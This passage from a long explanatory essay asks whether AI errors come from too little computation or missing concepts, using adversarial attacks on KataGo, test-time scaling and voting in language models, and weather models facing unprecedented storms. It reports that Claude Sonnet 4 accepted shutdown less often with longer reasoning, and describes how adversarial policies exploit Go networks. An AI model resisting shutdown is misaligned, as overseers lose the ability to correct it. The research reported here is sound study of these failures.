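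That is a large difference for a change of three blocks, but nobody retrained the attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's first repair also looked excellent until someone retrained the attacker against it. The networks were also small, so the result may not apply to the strongest programs.

The same experiment shows that self-play cannot be the only cause of the failures. The convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games, without self-play, and still lost most of its games from circular positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions that its own style avoids. But large rings are rare in human games as well, and Wu says that a notable case turns up among top professionals only once every few years. A shortage of examples could therefore explain the failures after both kinds of training.

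In his interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network fully reliable on them. The outcome of a fight around a ring can depend on the liberties and eyes of each group, the liberties they share, and repeated captures elsewhere. These factors can combine in many ways, which makes the problem difficult. People usually grasp the idea from a few examples, but a network seems to need examples of most of the combinations.

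KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its training site announced the first official release to support them in July 2026, and in late August its volunteers' computers began switching to them for practice games. The site now lists a transformer as the strongest network with a reliable rating. The announcements don't mention circular groups, and the earlier experiments give reasons to expect either some improvement or very little. Retraining the attacker against the new networks would show how much they have improved.

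### Too little search or a missing concept?

With unlimited computation, the answer to both test questions is yes. The rules of Go determine whether each ring can be captured, and KataGo's tree search should find the best move given unlimited visits. A network that judged rings correctly would avoid the error without any more search. This matches the shopkeeper's case, in which the receipts already imply how many cartons are left.

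At any search budget that a player could use, the error is a representation gap. With ten million visits a move, KataGo still lost about 72 per cent of its games, but if it judged rings correctly, it could escape with few visits or none. Tseng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, writing that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. If Wu is right about the counting, it would be more exact to say that the network has a variable for liberties but connects it to the stones by a rule that fails on rings. The missing piece would then be a relation, and labelling a group as a ring would not be enough, because the network would also need to learn what a ring does to each kind of fight.

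One commentator on the later attacks suggested that some of them instead exploit limited look-ahead, with the attacker pushing the disaster just beyond the number of moves that the network can anticipate. The warning does come late, and search helps, but Wu's edited positions are evidence against this explanation for the circular attacks. Breaking the ring removed the network's error even though the inner group was still surrounded, which is hard to explain if the only problem was the distance to the capture.

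Tseng and colleagues found a different attack that seems more like a failure to look ahead. They call it the gift attack because KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo would need to capture one stone in return, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker arranges the position so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but as search increased, it became less effective faster than the circular attacks did. Wu describes it as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why search can correct it.

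Even so, the network's judgement is incomplete here too, because it does not take the repetition rule into account. One of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids, but Wu found that its predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. The first pump controller would have the same flaw if an engineer connected the thermometer without adding a term for temperature. Unlike the controller, KataGo also has a search that applies the rule exactly, and the trap is short enough for the search to reach the end of it.

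Go programs also used to misread ladders, and the remedy shows what adding the right variable can do. A ladder is a zigzag chase that may cross the whole board, so following one by search takes many moves, and its outcome often depends on a single distant stone. Wu gave KataGo's network an extra input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, so ordinary code does the calculation and the network receives the result. Because of countermeasures like this, ladders can no longer be used to beat the top programs consistently. Nobody has found an equally compact summary for fights around rings.

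Search may also become more effective once training has partly repaired the network's judgement. The success rate of Tseng and colleagues' attack on the December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. That is about 32 points for each tenfold increase in search, compared with 7 or 8 before the repairs. The comparison is rough because the attackers and ranges of search differ, and the next attacker did better at 65,536 visits against a newer network. Still, the difference fits the way the search works. Extra visits mostly repeat the mistake when the network misjudges nearly every position around a ring. If the network misjudges only some of them, the search has a better chance of reaching one it judges correctly while there is still time to save the stones.

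## Language models given more time to think

Developers can give a language model more computation without changing what it has learned, much as extra visits give KataGo more search with the same network. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as using extra computation on an answer while the model's parameters stay frozen. This nearly matches the condition in the computation question, so researchers can use language models to ask it about thousands of errors at once. Longer reasoning sometimes brings up a consideration that a quick answer left out. The omission still counts as a lack of computation, because the consideration was already in the parameters.

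Two methods are common. In the first, the model writes a longer line of reasoning before it answers. In the second, it attempts the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program returns the most frequent answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds a third method, a search over partial answers, which is closer to what KataGo does. It also warns that these methods fail in different ways.

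### What a vote removes

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that most of 25 attempts are right is

P = Σ C(25, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 13 to 25,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are the right ones. The same formula with other odd numbers of attempts gives the rest of the table.

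| Attempts | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting across many attempts tends to return whichever answer the model favours, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts make the error nearly certain. On a test where the model favours the right answer to half the questions and the wrong answer to the other half, the gains and losses cancel, and accuracy stays at 50 per cent however many attempts the model makes.

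With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 per cent of the time. If its wrong answers are split evenly among seven options, at 10 per cent each, a vote over many attempts picks the right answer. If 40 per cent of its attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote picks that one instead. The guide also states that voting always becomes more accurate with more attempts, which is false in the second case.

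Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered every question at least 64 times. Compared with a single attempt, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama. These percentages include drops of any size, so a question that a model got right once in 64 attempts counts as harmed if the majority vote is wrong, but some drops were large, up to 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

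Agreement among a model's attempts was little help in deciding when to trust the vote. On the questions where the attempts agreed most, the most common answer was right about half the time for Qwen and 29 per cent of the time for Llama. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also reports that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. Developers can let further reasoning, a computer program or a second model overrule the vote. However, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out that such a check can replace right answers as well as wrong ones. Its comparisons on competition mathematics show that a stronger second model can improve a weaker model's results, but they do not show that the pair does better than the stronger model alone.

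Neither of Bahuguna's models had training in long reasoning, which might change the results. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same parameters. Each model made eight attempts at 1,171 problems from five sets. On average, the models got fewer than half their attempts right on 37 per cent of the problems without reasoning and on 14 per cent with it. By the computation question, more calculation could prevent most of the errors that disappeared. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, likewise found across eight open models that the best achievable performance rose steadily with the computation budget, though no single method was best everywhere.

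The errors that remained with reasoning were more alike. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 30 per cent of the time without reasoning and 49 per cent with it. Matches became more common in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, and the pattern held when he looked only at problems that caused errors both with and without reasoning. Reasoning therefore left fewer errors, but voting among the model's answers is less likely to correct them. Some of these errors may come from a missing variable, but a model can also make the same algebra mistake repeatedly.

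### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate the consistent part of an error from the scattered part. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average:

error = bias² + variance.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the target is always 1. For the model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Together they equal its error rate of 0.40. For the model that is right 40 per cent of the time, the squared bias is 0.36 and the variance is 0.24. A model that is always wrong has a squared bias of 1 and no variance.

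Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this decomposition to ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 60 per cent for the first model above, 40 per cent for the second and zero for the third. A system can make fewer errors and still become more incoherent if its bias falls faster than its variance.

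Splitting errors into bias and variance describes their pattern but doesn't identify their cause. The pump controllers seem to link bias to a representation gap and variance to too little computation, since the first errs on every cold day, which is pure bias, while the second, with a single simulation, errs on half of them. But a controller with the right variables and a badly wrong failure rate would also err every time. And a language model that lacks the concept needed to answer a question may simply guess. Its answers would then scatter evenly over the options, and taking a vote among them would be no more accurate than a single guess.

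Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were the GPQA science questions, the MMLU general-knowledge test, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system would respond to situations such as being switched off. They assumed the answer keys were correct, so an error in a key would have counted as bias in the model.

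Incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so this could reflect difficulty alone. The researchers therefore also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

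Only the last of these comparisons sets the amount of computation from outside the model, which is necessary for testing whether too little computation causes oversights. In the others, the model decides how long to reason, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. The budget result also fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors more alike, although the main finding about reasoning length seems to contradict it. But Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compare longer reasoning with shorter.

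As the voting example suggests, averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, but did not change the bias.

Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, bias on MMLU fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions as the models grew. Variance fell quickly on the easy questions but slowly on the hardest, so the remaining errors on hard questions tended to be more scattered, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, but Llama 3 did not. In these families at least, consistent error on ordinary test questions shrinks with capability. However, Althoubi cites 2025 work by Tan and colleagues, who looked for questions on which all fifteen of a model's answers were wrong in the same way and found that such errors stayed level or became more common in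 larger models.

### An experiment with no missing variable

The clearest evidence that consistent errors fade as models grow comes from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves downhill towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. Each training example paired a position with the optimizer's next step. The trained models then took 2,048 steps of their own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models did better, and their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

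This counts against any general claim that consistent errors survive as systems improve, but the experiment cannot show what happens when a model lacks a variable, because the task gives the model everything it needs. The optimizer's step depends only on the position and the shape of the bowl, which never changes, and the model receives all four coordinates. The training data contain about 80 million steps taken around the same lowest point, and they show exactly the behaviour the experimenters want. A comparable pump controller would have a thermometer, a model that uses it and a record full of cold days, and nobody would expect it to keep making the same mistake as its model grew.

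Its variance also differs from the scatter that a vote removes, because it is the spread of end points across different starts. The models always chose their most probable next token, so repeating a run from the same start would give the same path and leave this variance unchanged. A missing variable could also show up as variance in this set-up. If omitting it pushed the path too far left from some starts and too far right from others, the errors would cancel in the average and leave no bias.

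Hägele and colleagues discuss a related limit. They divide bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly, because greater capability would drive the other errors towards zero. Their reasoning about goals also applies to a world model's errors in novel situations, which a closer fit to the training data does not fix.

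### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More computation can also make answers less accurate when no vote is taken. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to show this and tested nine reasoning models on them: three versions of Claude, three OpenAI models, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In one set-up, they told the model roughly how many tokens to use and asked it to use them all, except that for the OpenAI models they chose a low, medium or high setting. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, drew five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer.

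| Task | With a larger budget | Among answers of the model's own length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects among irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting two objects among irrelevant program code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved | Claude Opus 4 fell by less |
| Predicting students' grades without examples | Four models got worse, one improved, four had no clear trend | Two models got worse; the rest had no clear trend |
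| Logic puzzles with many clues | Four models improved; five had no clear trend | All nine got worse |

The logic puzzle results show why the two columns should be read separately. Every model did worse in its longer answers, but none clearly did worse with a larger budget, and four did better. In the longest answers, the models often second-guessed themselves repeatedly and searched through every possible arrangement. The extra reasoning may have caused the mistakes, or the models may have reasoned for longer because they were already struggling with the puzzle.

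In the counting tasks, larger token budgets did make the Claude models less accurate. The question in one prompt was how many games you have if you have a board game and a video game. The prompt also included irrelevant details, such as a 13 per cent chance that the games came from abroad. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered two. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote more than once that the answer might simply be two, but then abandoned that correct reading, multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

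A familiar setting could also mislead the models. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, they gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with more reasoning. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

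Gema and colleagues found no marked decline with longer reasoning, however, in the three models they tried on standard arithmetic problems, and distractions from unrelated subjects such as philosophy barely hurt performance. Telling Claude Opus 4 that it need not use its whole budget made its performance fall less on the program-code task. In a separate set of safety questions, most results were flat or noisy, but with more reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off 47 per cent of the time, down from 60. This was a change in the model's stated preference, so there was no fact for it to overlook.

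All nine models came out in 2025, and their developers have since released successors, so current systems may not show declines of the same size. Althoubi's comparison is more recent but also uses models from 2025.

### Study hours, sleep and stress

The grades task is the closest to the pump example, because the outcome depends largely on a known variable. Each prompt listed a student's hours of study, sleep, exercise and socialising, stress level and gender, and the model had to give a grade between 0 and 10. In the real records, study hours had by far the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73 out of a maximum of 1.

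Study hours were therefore in every prompt. When Claude Opus 4 answered without extended reasoning, its predictions tracked study hours fairly well. As its reasoning budget grew, they tracked sleep and stress more closely and study hours less. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9, and had a grade of 7.3. The model predicted 7.2 with no extended reasoning, 6.7 with a short budget and 5 with a long one. In its longest reasoning, the model counted the study time in the student's favor, then concluded that exhaustion must have cancelled the benefit.

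So the deciding variable was present, but the model gave it too little weight and gave less useful variables too much. The case therefore belongs in the bottom row of the diagnosis table, with the errors that come from a wrong value. More computation made the error worse. When Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt, every model became more accurate, and the decline with longer reasoning disappeared for all except o3-mini. The examples showed the models how much the existing variables mattered, without adding a new kind of variable.

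A model's failure to improve with more thinking therefore does not prove that a variable is missing from its world model. It rules out a simple shortage of computation at the budgets tested, but the model may be weighting known variables wrongly, following a misleading cue, or repeating a mistake it could recognise. Showing that a variable is missing also requires testing whether the model represents it.

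A variant of the grades task is close to such a test. Gema and colleagues rearranged the data into groups so that, within each group, students who studied more had lower grades, although the relation across all students was still positive. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the same group as the student in question, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group. Neither figure changed noticeably between 100 and 20,000 tokens of reasoning. In the second case, every example came from one group, so the examples contained no information about how another group's grades would differ. This is novelty on a small scale, and examples from the right group removed most of the error without extra reasoning.

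## Weather models facing storms stronger than any they learned from

Two kinds of program now forecast the weather, and they differ in how they handle storms unlike any seen before. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and starts from an estimate of the current weather in each. It uses equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture to calculate the weather a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind, whose high-resolution forecast uses boxes 0.1 degrees wide, or about 11 kilometres. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of some 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points to show the range of likely outcomes.

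A thundercloud is smaller than a grid box, so the model uses a rough formula for the average effect of such clouds. A finer grid replaces some of these formulas with direct calculation. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples their number, and the model usually has to halve its time steps too, so the computation rises about eightfold. The errors that a finer grid removes come from too little computation, because the physics and the observations stay the same. Other errors remain because nobody knows the starting weather exactly, and small mistakes in it grow within days.

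A learned model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and returns the state roughly 6 to 24 hours later, and it contains no equations of motion. Developers train it on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a record that ECMWF reconstructed from observations and a physics-based model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

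They argue that the networks forecast better because their data leaves out detail. They trained networks on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Some networks received all the variables, and others received only the slow ones, at longer intervals. The networks with complete data forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. Errors in the fast variables grow quickly and spread to the slow ones, whereas a network that never receives the fast variables learns only their average effect. So, unlike the thermometer in the pump example, an added variable can make a forecast worse even if it influences the outcome.

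### Removing the strongest storms from the record

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model can forecast tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example. Real storms are a poor test because few are strong enough and it is hard to tell what else the model could have learned from, so the researchers removed storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, which predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead, and measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa).

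The researchers deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the training data, including nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest. A control set lost a random quarter of the data but kept every strong storm. Two more sets left out the strong storms of only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each of these four sets and five more on the full record. They then used the networks to forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5 in ERA5, which underestimates the strength of cyclones.

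| Training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Full record | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter missing | About the same |
| Strong storms missing throughout the tropics | Pressure hardly fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms missing from one ocean | Every storm tested in that ocean intensified, many to well below 970 hPa, but less accurately than with the full record |

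In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour within a day. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full record had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. When the researchers started forecasts after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken, with its pressure moving back towards those in their training data.

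The same networks still matched the full-record networks on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of the strong ones. An average score would have hidden the fault, much as one hid the first pump controller's losses on cold days.

The reduced record did contain pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help with tropical cyclones because wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses.

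### A known variable in an unknown range

Unlike the first pump controller, which had no variable for temperature, FourCastNet includes pressure and wind and receives their current values. It still fails, so the problem isn't a missing variable. More computation with the same networks doesn't help. The researchers ran each of the five networks from 51 slightly different starting points, and none of the forecasts reproduced the lowest pressures realistically.

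The networks have not learned how a tropical cyclone develops once its pressure drops below 988 hPa. This is better described as a representation gap than as a wrong value, because although the networks return a number for such storms, nothing in the reduced record determines what it should be. The gap comes from a narrower form of novelty than before, since the deciding variable did vary in the training data, but not far enough.

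A controller with a thermometer could at least detect that a cold morning was outside its records. The same check works for a cyclone whose central pressure has already fallen below 988 hPa when the forecast begins. If the forecast begins earlier, all the readings are within range, and the network then predicts a storm at the edge of its training data or just beyond it. The check might flag that prediction, but forecasters would still see a moderate Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming. The check also has to compare tropical cyclones only with other tropical cyclones, because 975 hPa is not unusual in a North Atlantic winter storm.

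### Dubai's rain and experience from elsewhere

The last row of the table is more encouraging. Networks trained without the Pacific's strong storms forecast 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms about as well as the full-record networks did. They had evidently learned something from strong cyclones in other oceans that also applied in the Pacific, even though their inputs implicitly include location.

A real storm gave a similar result. In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100-kilometre-wide square around Dubai, according to ERA5. The most that had fallen there in the training period was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned models GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

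The 2024 Dubai storm was of a common type, and the training data contained many like it elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more, up to 126 millimetres. Wind and humidity at Dubai were each within their local range, and only their combination, the amount of moisture moving north, had no precedent there. Sun and colleagues suspected that GraphCast had learned from the storms elsewhere, which they call translocation, rather than extrapolating from weaker rain at Dubai. To test this, they trained it further on ten years of data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres. They left the Dubai data unchanged, so the cap should not affect a model that extrapolates from local rain. The forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to slightly over 30 millimetres, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

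This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rainfall in one region to another, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. Capping the rain replaces the strong examples with false ones, in which a great deal of moisture produces only 30 millimetres. A model that could have extrapolated from accurate data might well learn a ceiling from those. The cyclone experiment removed the storms instead, so it tests extrapolation better.

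Learned weather models can also underpredict storms that are within the range of their training data. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres for the five heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020–2023. Each brought 90 or more, which was still well inside the range GraphCast had trained on. Learned models tend to blur fine detail, partly because training penalises a sharp peak in slightly the wrong place twice, once for the rain that did not fall and once for the rain that the forecast missed. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. Its training data was the same both times, so blurring probably explains the low five-day figure more than the storm's rarity does.

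### Do learned models miss records?

These experiments don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location on land outside Antarctica broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many of these are neighbouring grid points counted separately for the same event. On all weather together, GraphCast and FuXi mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast, as did a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, on wind. On the record-breaking cases, the physics-based forecast was better than all three at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which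 the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the AI and physics-based models were forecasting different things. Developers often train AI models that give a single forecast to minimise squared error, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best forecast. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 38 or 42 degrees, with equal probability, and the record is 41. The best single forecast is 40, so a model trained this way would never forecast a record even if it had the probabilities right. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 42. The gap between the average and the actual outcome also tends to widen as the outcome becomes more extreme, so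 averaging could produce part of the apparent cap. Pangu-Weather's developers minimised absolute error instead, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues note, but that favours the median outcome, which also gives little weight to unlikely extremes.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on cases selected using forecasts instead of observations, and the physics-based model still did better. That test used the same kind of learned model as before, but they expected newer models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because these models learn from the same historical data.

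For land temperatures in 2022, however, Wessel and colleagues found that two such models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN, predicted heat records better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. A routine statistical correction lowered the ECMWF figure to 9 to 16 per cent, removing its disadvantage on this measure. On a score for the predicted probability of a record three days ahead, the corrected ensemble was 14 per cent better than the raw one, GenCast was 21 per cent better and FGN was 24 per cent better.

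So we can no longer safely claim that learned models in general do worse on records, at least for heat. It is still unclear whether they can extrapolate, because both studies count records place by place, and 41 degrees may be a record in one city but ordinary in another a thousand kilometres south. Given the Dubai case, a learned model could probably forecast many such records using what it learned from data on other places. A heatwave beyond anything comparable in the worldwide training data would be a harder test, but a count of local records does not isolate such cases.

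### Better tracks, winds still too weak

The newer models' cyclone forecasts are similarly mixed. An earlier comparison, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. These storms had unusual paths, regardless of their strength.

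Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, used 178 cyclones to test three learned models that forecast a range of outcomes. They compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3 with ECMWF's ensemble on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, and compared FGN and a newer version of GenCast on 53 storms from 2025. They scored each location forecast by the probability it gave to the storm's actual position, and left out storms that too few ensemble members had reproduced.

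| Model | Storms scored | Share on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 106 (2021–2023) | 58% |
| GenCast | 106 (2021–2023) | 68% |
| GenCast, newer version | 41 (2025) | 78% |
| FGN | 41 (2025) | about 90% |

The 2025 models also improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger margin around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, which is the reverse of what one would expect if they were good only at ordinary weather. (The ensemble itself changed between the two periods, so the rise down the table is not all due to better learned models.)

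The peak winds in FGN's and GenCast's storms were still too weak in the earlier part of the forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. But the relation between wind and pressure was nearly right. When Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the simulated storms by wind and by pressure, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in ECMWF's own analyses of the storms. The developers had trained both models further on those analyses, but their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5, where cyclones are too weak. The comparison cannot prove that the bias comes from ERA5. If it does, the cause is wrong values in the training data, and the models could make the same error on storms like those they learned from.

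Better data about cyclones seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as good as those the leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. Its inputs were on a far coarser grid than those of regional physics-based models. A model can therefore forecast a storm's strength well from coarse inputs, and some errors that seem to come from too little computation may come from too few suitable training examples.

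None of these evaluations removed strong storms from the training data, so they do not contradict the FourCastNet experiment. They show that learned models are improving quickly on rare weather of kinds included in their training data.

### What each remedy would do

A larger network can fit the existing data more closely, but data without strong cyclones do not show how a strong cyclone behaves. Sun and colleagues used one network design throughout and did not test the effect of size. Chalumeau and colleagues compared models of widely varying size, including GenCast, with 57 million parameters, and FourCastNet 3, with 711 million. GenCast located cyclones better, and FourCastNet 3 had the smaller wind error for about the first six days, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. Zhang and colleagues found that learned models of different designs tended to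 make errors on the same records, and they suggest that the shared training data could be the reason.

More data of the same kind helps only if it includes strong storms. Removing the quarter of the record with the strong storms from FourCastNet's training data ruined its forecasts of them, though removing a random quarter did no harm. Waiting for new examples is slow. In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues estimate that such rain falls there about once in 150 years, with a range of 38 to 140,000 years. At the 150-year estimate, a 40-year record has a 77 per cent chance of containing no such event, and an 80-year record has a 59 per cent chance. Giving rare storms more weight in training makes better use of those on record but doesn't add any that are missing.

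Physical constraints are a popular suggestion, and the cyclone experiment gives some reason for doubt. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the winds around a tropical cyclone roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling wind. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but they broke it about equally with and without strong storms in the training data. The full-record networks got the strength of the storms roughly right anyway. The equation also has no term for change over time. It links wind to pressure at one moment, and a network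 could obey it perfectly while forecasting that a storm will weaken. Constraints that govern how a storm develops might do more. Zhang and colleagues see promise in hybrid models that keep the physical equations and use networks for some of the rough formulas.

A physics-based model can simulate storms that nobody has observed, and developers can add them to the training data. Most runs produce ordinary weather, so developers have to search for the few that produce extremes. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search with a learned model that can quickly forecast which simulations are heading towards an extreme, so that computer time goes to those. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from real storms instead. Slightly altering the conditions before Hurricane Fiona of 2022 produced a storm that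 turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

The difference between FourCastNet trained with and without strong storms suggests how much simulated storms could help, if they are realistic. Sun and colleagues caution that nobody has yet worked out how to place artificial cyclones in realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts. They are more doubtful about generating the storms with another learned model, because that model would have to go beyond its own training data.

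Computation can therefore fill this gap if it is used to run a physics-based model, whose equations already cover storms stronger than any on record, and the learned model is then trained on the simulated storms. Running the learned model for longer would not fill it. Someone also has to decide which storms to simulate. If the physics-based model leaves out something that matters in the strongest cyclones, the simulated storms will leave it out too, and so will the learned model.

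## AI agents that must decide what a model contains

People chose the variables for the pump controllers and the weather models. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system must decide for herself which quantities exist, which of them her instruments cannot measure, and how they act on one another before she can estimate any numbers. Physicists call this trial form of a model an ansatz. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gave this job to nine language models. Each acted as an agent that bought experiments on a simulated system and wrote a short program to describe it, and it passed if the program predicted further experiments well enough. The researchers know the true program, so they can put its structure into a failed investigation and check whether the result would have been a pass. This tests almost directly whether the agent failed because its model lacked a variable.

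### Buying experiments on a hidden ecosystem

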